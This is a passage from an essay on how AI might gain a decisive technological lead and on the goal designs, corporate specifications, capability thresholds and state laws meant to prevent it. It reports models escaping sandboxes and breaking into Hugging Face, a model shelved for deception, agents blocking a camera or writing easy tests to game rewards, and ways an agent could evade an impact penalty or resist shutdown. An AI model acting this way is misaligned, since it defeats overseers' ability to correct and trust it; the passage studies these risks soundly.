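Better researchers need fewer experiments, so the estimate also depends on how well AI does research. METR measures one part of this with "time horizons". It gives a model tasks that skilled people have also done, or whose difficulty METR has estimated, and finds the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI works on it.

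*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, after 6.2 more doublings, in the autumn of 2028.

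The horizon estimates are uncertain. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for an earlier model had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. At the present pace, an error of that size would move the date when AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

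A larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble invention. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can quickly mark an answer right or wrong, but it is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show.

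METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed further supports the case for rapid invention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

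AI research also has an advantage over most physical invention, because its experiments run on computers the company already owns. A doubling in the speed of AI research might not carry over to chemistry, where somebody has to prepare the surface and wait for the reaction. Faster AI research could still help chemistry indirectly, by producing models that choose experiments well and so need fewer of them, but this takes the kind of judgement models lacked when METR asked them to design tests.

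## Designing goals that give less reason to seek superiority

Even an AI that could invent quickly would seek much better technology only if its goal made the technology worth having. Developers influence that goal through training, so several researchers have looked for goals, or rules for choosing actions, that would keep an AI useful but give it little to gain from out-inventing everyone else. Most of their proposals weaken only one reason for seeking or using superior technology, and some would also prevent inventions that people want.

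### Thirty-two paperclips

The simplest proposal is a bounded goal, one that an agent can fully or almost fully achieve with limited resources. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom considered an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. A small machine and some wire would be enough. But Bostrom pointed out that an agent that maximises expected utility could then use extra resources to check that it had made 32 and that they all met the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking, and acquiring resources to do so, until some other action had a higher expected utility.

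Suppose that the agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. A better scanner would let it find and replace a faulty paperclip, raising the chance of success to 99.9 per cent. Its expected utility would rise from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. If developing the scanner doesn't otherwise reduce its utility, the agent has enough reason to develop it, and even a gain of a billionth would be enough. If developing the scanner reduces its utility by 0.01, the agent would end up with 0.989, so it would do better not to develop it.

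A penalty one-tenth as large would still stop the testing fairly soon, because each round in the table removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Round | Chance of success afterwards | Gain | Gain after a cost of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

The agent tests once and stops. A loss of 0.001 would hardly deter an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible, because a technology that made a billion extra paperclips would be worth far more to it.

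An agent may even give up an ability that is no longer useful. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A bounded AI that had finished its task might similarly shut down its laboratory if keeping it running had some disadvantage for the AI.

That cost has to be part of the AI's final goal. If it comes only from people charging for electricity or threatening to switch the AI off, the AI could escape it by taking control. Bostrom warned against relying on such outside incentives. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits from doing so would stop as soon as it could benefit more from doing something else.

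A goal can also be small in one respect and unlimited in another. An AI told to keep 32 paperclips safe for ever would never finish. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe. It could use them to build stronger defences around the planet, and computers to work out better ways of using the planet's own resources. This would take few resources to begin, since one successful self-copying probe could start the expansion.

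In another version, the agent accepts any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. This "satisficing" rule removes the reason for endless tests, but it allows plans that do far more than the task requires. An agent that only needs to bend some wire could still choose a plan that involves seizing a steelworks first. Developers would need another rule for choosing among the plans that pass.

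Bounded goals do little to prevent useful invention when people know what they want. For example, "develop one safe vaccine against HIV" is a bounded goal that nobody has yet achieved. A bounded goal can also make an AI easy to satisfy, and so less inclined to risk attempting a takeover. But businesses may prefer open-ended goals, because they nearly always benefit from more sales or lower costs.

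### Sampling from what people would do

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed "quantilization", which changes how an agent chooses rather than what it values. The agent starts with a range of actions that people trust, such as the plans skilled employees would come up with, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps only the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. If b(a) is the original probability of action a, then

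chance of choosing a = b(a) / q

if a is in the best fraction, and zero otherwise. (An action on the boundary gets only part of its share.)

A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was to begin with. Suppose one in a million of the employees' plans would create a technology that people couldn't control, and would also make the most paperclips. A maximiser would choose that plan every time, but a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent would choose it at most once in 10,000 times, even if nobody had recognised the danger. With q at one in a million, the guarantee would allow the quantilizer to choose the plan every time.

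The protection also weakens with repetition. An agent that made 1,000 independent choices a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, would have about a 10 per cent chance of disaster every day. The actions in the original range also have to be safe when an AI takes them. A plan to write a self-improving program may be harmless when an ordinary employee attempts it and fails, but an AI might succeed.

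The same limit applies to useful inventions as to dangerous ones. If a skilled chemist would find a particular drug once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer with q at 1 per cent would find it at most once in 10 million. Its work would be like what people produce on their best day in a hundred, which is valuable but wouldn't take the system far beyond human technology. Developers could add its tested successes to the trusted range and repeat the process, but the safety of each addition would then depend on how good the tests were.

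### Charging for impact

An impact penalty subtracts something from an AI's reward when it changes the world too much. Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power came up earlier, worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli on a version called attainable utility preservation. The agent receives

R(a) − λ × the average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|.

R(a) is the task reward for action a. Qᵢ(a) measures how well the agent could achieve another goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) measures the same thing after the agent does nothing. The average is over a set of other goals, which developers can pick at random, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

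Powerful technology would make an agent better at achieving many different goals, so this formula penalises it without anyone listing dangerous inventions. Suppose making paperclips with an existing machine earns a reward of 1 and changes the agent's other abilities by an average of 0.01, while building a new kind of factory earns 1.2 but changes them by 0.4. With λ at 1, the machine scores 0.99 and the factory 0.8, so the agent uses the machine. With λ at 0.1, it would build the factory. With λ above 100, it would do nothing, because even the machine would score below zero.

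The penalty can also discourage an agent from resisting shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it able to achieve very little. Blocking the switch would greatly change what it could achieve, so the penalty would be large. In small grid-based games, Turner and colleagues found that their method also kept agents from causing irreversible side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner.

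The formula measures only one agent's abilities, so a clever agent might get around it. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied such penalties, pointed out that the agent could build a second agent that restrains the first. The first agent's abilities would then hardly change, while the second acted freely. Omohundro's chess robot would evade a ban on self-modification in much the same way.

The more general a useful invention is, the more likely the penalty is to block it. A cattle vaccine would do little for an AI's other goals, so the penalty might allow it. A cheap, light battery would help with almost all of them, so the penalty would be largest for some of the technologies that people most want. Developers could lower λ for an approved project, but they would then be relying on their own judgement of the project rather than on the formula.

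### Accepting the off switch

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers. A corrigible AI has less reason to use superior technology against people, even if it still has reason to develop it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong write that such an AI would let its programmers change it or turn it off and wouldn't deceive them. It would also repair broken safety measures, or at least warn people about them, and pass on the same dispositions to any AI it built.

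They found it surprisingly hard to write a goal that has even part of this effect. Their "shutdown problem" is to design an AI that stops when people press a button but has no reason to prevent or cause the press. Suppose an AI expects 100 units of value from carrying on and 20 from shutting down. It would give up almost 80 units to keep people away from the button. If the developers raised the value of shutdown to 120, the AI would want them to press the button and might behave alarmingly to make sure they did.

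One remedy is to compensate the AI for exactly what it loses when people press the button. Adding 80 units whenever they do gives it 100 either way. But an AI that is indifferent to the button being pressed has no reason to keep it working, so it wouldn't give up even one unit to repair it or to fit a similar button to a successor. A fixed bonus would also be too small if a new invention raised the value of carrying on to 1,000, because the AI would again lose by letting people stop it, this time by 900 units.

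The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed avoiding this delicate balance by training agents to have preferences between outcomes only when they run for the same length of time in both. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent, because even a slight improvement to one option would decide the matter for someone who was indifferent. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician usually still can't after hearing that the lawyer's job pays a pound more. Small changes in what each outcome offers would likewise not give the agent a preference between running for a shorter or longer time, so its designers don't have to calculate the exact compensation.

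Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips a day and can use one paperclip's worth of effort to guard its off switch. Guarding the switch raises the agent's chance of running for a second day from 50 to 99 per cent.

| Action | Paperclips if it runs for one day | Paperclips if it runs for two days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 |
| Guard the switch | 9 | 19 |

An ordinary maximiser guards the switch because it expects 18.9 paperclips if it does and 15 if it leaves the switch alone. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is and compares the numbers within each column. Guarding the switch yields fewer paperclips in both columns, so the agent leaves it alone.

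Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in this way. The agents collected coins in a small grid and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The reward shrank each time an agent repeated a run length it had already chosen. The agents learned to vary the length more or less at random while still collecting coins efficiently at each length.

Thornley's design removes a reason for an agent to resist shutdown, but not its reason to seek better technology. The agent would build a new machine if that raised its output to 12 paperclips in one day or 30 in two. That is good for useful invention, but the agent would also have reason to overpower people on the first morning if doing so raised its output whether it ran for one day or two.

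### Rewarding one step at a time

Developing technology often takes effort now and brings benefits later, so an AI that cared only about its next step would rarely have reason to do it. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which uses this idea without making the AI useless.

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the whole series of rewards that follow it:

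r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the immediate reward and γ the discount factor. An action that sets up a later reward therefore becomes more likely, even if the designers would hate the way it does so. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action looks for the future. The later results never feed back into the training of the earlier step.

In one of DeepMind's experiments, an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, although the designers wanted it to push in only one. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others. The agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training rewarded it for writing tests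 that its own program would easily pass, whereas with MONA the tests were judged before the program existed.

Blocking the camera is a small example of gaining an advantage now to escape control later. MONA removes the reward for that kind of preparation unless the overseer approves of it. It doesn't remove the reward for a harmful act that pays off within a single step, and it can't guarantee that the AI won't form long-term goals of its own. An AI that has to propose sensible long-term plans needs to understand long-term consequences, and training might also teach the AI to care about them.

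The method permits useful inventions as long as overseers can see their promise. A chemist might approve an odd experiment because it could reveal how a catalyst works. But if an AI became much better than people at choosing research directions, overseers would turn down many of its best ideas. A company that trained its AI on results instead might then get more inventions.

### Forbidding particular technologies

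A developer could also give an AI a final goal that rules out certain technologies, but would have to specify which ones. Bostrom counts such a goal as an exception to his claim that even a singleton would have reason to seek technological perfection. A list of known dangers, such as nerve agents and self-copying machines, would omit weapons that nobody has thought of, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use such a weapon. A ban on anything that would help an AI overpower people would cover unknown weapons, but it could also cover faster chips, better batteries and most advances in software.

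The wording also has to make clear whether the AI should dislike the technology itself or only its own part in developing it. An AI that disliked the technology would have reason to stop people from inventing it, perhaps by spying on their laboratories. If it disliked only doing the work, it might persuade a company to do it instead.

Then there is the strength of the aversion. One worth 10 units would restrain an AI whose goal could never be worth more than 1, but not an AI that expected 1,000 units from the forbidden technology. An absolute ban avoids that comparison. Almost any research has some tiny chance of contributing to a weapon, though, and an AI that could never accept such a chance would do no research. Developers might instead forbid only projects with more than a 1 per cent chance of producing the technology. Ten independent projects with a 0.9 per cent chance each would all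 be allowed, and together they would have a chance of

1 − 0.991¹⁰ ≈ 8.6 per cent.

A narrow aversion to something well understood, such as making smallpox more contagious, would be much easier to state and would prevent little useful invention. But it would do little to stop an AI from gaining superiority in other ways.

### What developers now write

Some of the same ideas appear in the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications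 within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. The revision also adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026), which amounts to corrigibility.

Faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, could also limit an AI's pursuit of technology. Someone who asks for cheaper steel presumably doesn't want the AI to end up controlling the steel industry. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) had already distinguished the company's own goal of benefiting humanity from the goals it wants its models to pursue. The distinction matters because almost any powerful technology could serve an aim that broad.

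OpenAI also wants its models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says they need judgement because they are taking more consequential actions, but that they must stay faithful to human intent and oversight. Those two demands can conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version much like the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples are little help with a hard case, such as a government that lawfully asks an AI to develop a technology that would leave the country permanently dependent on it.

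Microsoft leaves less to judgement in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and covers the company's own models. Microsoft ranks predictable safety and control above all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). Models must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, conceal what they do, or widen the goals they are given. Neither users nor operators can override the bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Any AI to which a model delegates work must accept limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions, which would prevent a model from evading its limits by building a second agent.

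The ban on widening goals probably restrains an AI less than it seems to. A model that Microsoft told to halve a data centre's electricity use could develop a new kind of chip, take over the neighbouring power station, or do both, without changing its final goal. Restraining it would depend mostly on the broader requirement to stay within the bounds an operator has set.

Microsoft also wants its AI to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Finishing a task by breaking the rules would therefore earn no credit. This puts obeying the rules above completing the task, and it addresses the shortcuts that agents take when the permitted route is blocked. Whether a model learns this priority depends on how Microsoft trains it.

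### From a written goal to a trained one

Suppose that an AI can finish a task 60 per cent of the time by following the rules and 95 per cent of the time by taking a forbidden shortcut. If training gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and nothing for a breach, the shortcut ought to earn nothing. But reviewers who notice only 30 per cent of breaches would give it an average reward of

0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67,

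which is more than the 0.60 for obeying the rules. They would have to catch about 37 per cent of the breaches before obedience paid better. The written rule is the same in both cases, yet with the less observant reviewers the training teaches the AI to break it.

An AI can learn the wrong goal even when its rewards are flawless. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with an agent trained to play a simple video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still get through the level skillfully, but it had learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Similarly, a model that always accepts shutdown in training might have learned to accept it only in situations that resemble training.

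Small errors matter most when a goal is finely balanced. The paperclip agent declined to develop a scanner because the gain, 0.009, was smaller than its aversion to developing it, 0.01. If training made that aversion just over 10 per cent weaker than the developers intended, the agent would develop the scanner. An aversion of 0.1 would leave far more room for error but would also deter the agent from inventions worth up to 0.1.

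Neither company's document yet describes what its models reliably do. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring other ways to train them. Microsoft opened its draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In the sandbox tests described earlier, clear instructions greatly reduced escape attempts, so written rules have some effect, at least on short tasks.

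### Managing instrumental goals

Some instrumental goals would remain under any of these designs. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that developers should therefore manage them rather than try to eliminate them. The argument uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Bricks don't become a house by nature, but someone who decides to build a house needs bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. In the same way, if developers reward long-term planning and then put an AI where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary even though nobody asked for it.

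Fourie thinks other instrumental behaviour arises by accident, when separate causes happen to meet. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market to buy vegetables and runs into someone who owes him money. ROME's unexplained cryptocurrency mining might have been an accident of this kind. Developers can't foresee every such coincidence in a complicated system, so Fourie recommends limiting the actions open to an AI and, for now, limiting how far ahead it plans, so that it less often needs to survive or gain extra resources.

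This is reasonable advice, and quantilization and MONA are two ways of following it. But "necessary" is too strong a word for technological superiority. An AI that makes 32 paperclips will always need some wire, but it doesn't need better technology than everyone else. A well-designed goal could therefore remove the AI's reason to seek superiority while leaving it with ordinary instrumental goals.

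Managing an instrumental goal also works only while people can still correct the AI. If it buys too much computing time one month, its owners can cut its budget the next. They could no longer correct it once it had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

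## Overseeing the growth of AI capability

If a large enough technical lead would permanently end people's ability to correct an AI, they have to check how it behaves before it gains that lead, while its abilities are still growing. In RAND's model of rival economies, for example, restrictions imposed after an intelligence explosion had begun rarely worked.

Such checks can be worthwhile even if an irreversible lead is unlikely. Suppose that a six-month delay gives up benefits worth 1 unit, and that permanently losing control would be a loss of 1,000 units. The delay is well worth it if it lowers the chance of that loss by 0.5 percentage points, which saves 5 units on average, but not if it lowers the chance by only 0.05 points, which saves half a unit. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI down is about the size of that reduction, which depends on how people use the time and who moves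 ahead in the meantime.

### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. Developers set thresholds in advance because a company with a valuable new model has a strong incentive to decide that it is safe enough. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 edition sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

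A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when it helps the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

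Automated research is the most important threshold for the takeover argument because it is the most likely way for a small lead to become a large one. But the second sign, a sustained fivefold speedup, would appear late. If research ran at five times its old speed for three months before anyone declared the threshold crossed, OpenAI would already have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is still well short of fivefold.

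Developers also have to test often enough. Suppose a model has 60 per cent of the ability that would be dangerous, and that this ability grows by 10 per cent a month. It will reach the danger point in

ln(1/0.6) / ln(1.1) ≈ 5.4 months,

so a company that tested every six months would find out too late. If AI research assistants raised the growth to 20 per cent a month, the company would have only 2.8 months. A threshold therefore needs to be some way below the danger point, and the margin has to widen as research speeds up.

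### Thresholds and pauses in 2026

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this threshold led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards, including for release, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough.

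OpenAI was revising its rules at the same time, after two models it was testing escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing needs. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. A company should be able to learn from a serious incident, but outsiders can't rely very much on a threshold that the company can rewrite as its models approach it.

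Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Any company can defend such a change with the usual argument that a careful company that stops alone leaves the lead to less careful ones, and if they all accept that argument, none will stop. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited the February decision.

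Anthropic can still choose to pause. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November the company delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) If the company really is working at twice its former pace, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a three-month delay would have before.

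OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercial launch, but they stopped this one because of how the model behaved, not because it was too capable. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

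Cancelling a model's release doesn't undo its training. The company could still use the model for research, which is where a technological lead would probably begin. OpenAI went further in September, when it temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

### A limit relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on capability limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

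Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

A relative limit depends on which people the AI is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare it with people who are using AI, but then each new model could raise the limit on the next by making its users more capable. Comparing it with unaided people would avoid this, though it would ignore improvements in people's ability to check an AI's work.

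The proposal also lacks most of what a working agreement would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty for companies that break the rules, though they suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI intends to speed up AI research. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) made an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals and expected that AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that people need AI's help to make AI safe, and also called for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. Their plan works only if automation helps safety research at least as much as it helps capability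 research.

### Measuring capability by perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a yardstick for the limits a week before Altman and Brockman's post, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

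(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three words of a sentence. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that assigned each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Here the loss falls from about 1.39 to 0.69.

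To predict text well, a model has to learn a lot about the world, so lower loss usually goes with greater ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Overseers could use this forecast as a warning before the model learns to carry out long tasks.

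Kaplan nevertheless thinks loss would be a poor limit on its own, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, along with the models' scores on an Anthropic index that combines many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
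| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

Loss can also change without a matching change in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The measured abilities of OpenAI's models haven't started improving faster to the same extent, and researchers don't agree on why.

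Kaplan's other objections are that loss is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be harder to keep safe. For example, a company close to the limit could stop pretraining slightly early and make up the difference in the later stage. It could also choose how to measure loss. Models process text in pieces called tokens, which may be smaller than words. If the three words in the example were split into six tokens with the same combined probability, 1/64, the perplexity would drop from 4 to 2 even though the model predicted the text no better. Companies would need to agree on the text and the units, and each currently uses its own.

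The two companies' positions are closer than this dispute suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss and other measurements, so the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are evidence against a limit that nobody at OpenAI has proposed in quite that form. Kaplan supports sharing loss data and would add a test of the finished model's abilities, a test of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors would work inside the companies to check the results.

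The measure of research speed is the most relevant of these to how quickly a lead could grow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders would still depend on what a company let them publish, as METR did when it assessed Anthropic in October.

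### What three state laws require

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of this voluntary system into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

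New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on companies of the same size. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

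None of these laws sets a level of ability at which a company must stop. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state requires it to publish them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws, but says California still has to deal with the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

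California said that the Hugging Face break-in, one of the year's most serious incidents, didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The company had once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation (Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). That change would matter a great deal here, because an AI could gain a technical lead inside a company before anyone outside had used it.

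California may go further. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set its own safety standards and require independent testing at every stage of development. It also recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. If adopted, the cap would be the first power in any of the three states aimed directly at runaway growth in capability.

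### Models below the legal line

According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That puts them below the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53, whose approach New York and Illinois built on. The law also counts later training such as reinforcement learning, but Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning too, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

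The law still applies to Anthropic if even one of its models is above the 10²⁶ threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models, and guessed that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But a model below the threshold is not legally a frontier model, so the company may not have to publish a report on it or tell the state when it causes an incident. A rich company that kept every model below 10²⁶ could avoid the main duties, however capable its models were.

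The gap will widen as training methods improve. In an example based on Nesov's guesses, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take only 10²⁶ with methods three times as efficient. Legislators could lower the line to 10²⁵, but if the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, the same problem would return after

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A threshold based on tested abilities would stay relevant for longer than one based on computing power, though a company can test a model only after training at least part of it. The most practical rule would probably cover any company that spends enough on AI development, with tests to determine which of its models need the strictest checks. Computing power would still be a useful early sign that a company is planning something large.

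### Danger from aligned AI

Many of these checks are meant to catch an AI that disobeys. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that this focus is too narrow, because the main danger comes from the power of the technology. A superintelligence would speed up science, and a deep understanding of nature can be used to heal or to destroy. Its discoveries might include what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap ways to cause a catastrophe. Even an obedient AI could give such a recipe to anyone who asked.

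Suppose that a recipe is so cheap that a million people could follow it, and that each has a one in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent a year.

If it needed equipment that only 1,000 people had, the chance would be about 0.01 per cent. Everyone's AI is perfectly obedient in both cases.

Nielsen doubts that we can rely on a well-designed AI to refuse harmful requests, since somebody can remove the safeguards or build a system without them. Nielsen also worries that alignment work hastens the discoveries that make AI dangerous, because it makes AI more useful and easier to sell. How much of this is right depends partly on whether cheap recipes for ruin exist, which nobody knows. If they do, testing that a model is honest and obedient isn't enough to show that it is safe to release, and overseers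 also need to limit what it can invent.

### An international halt

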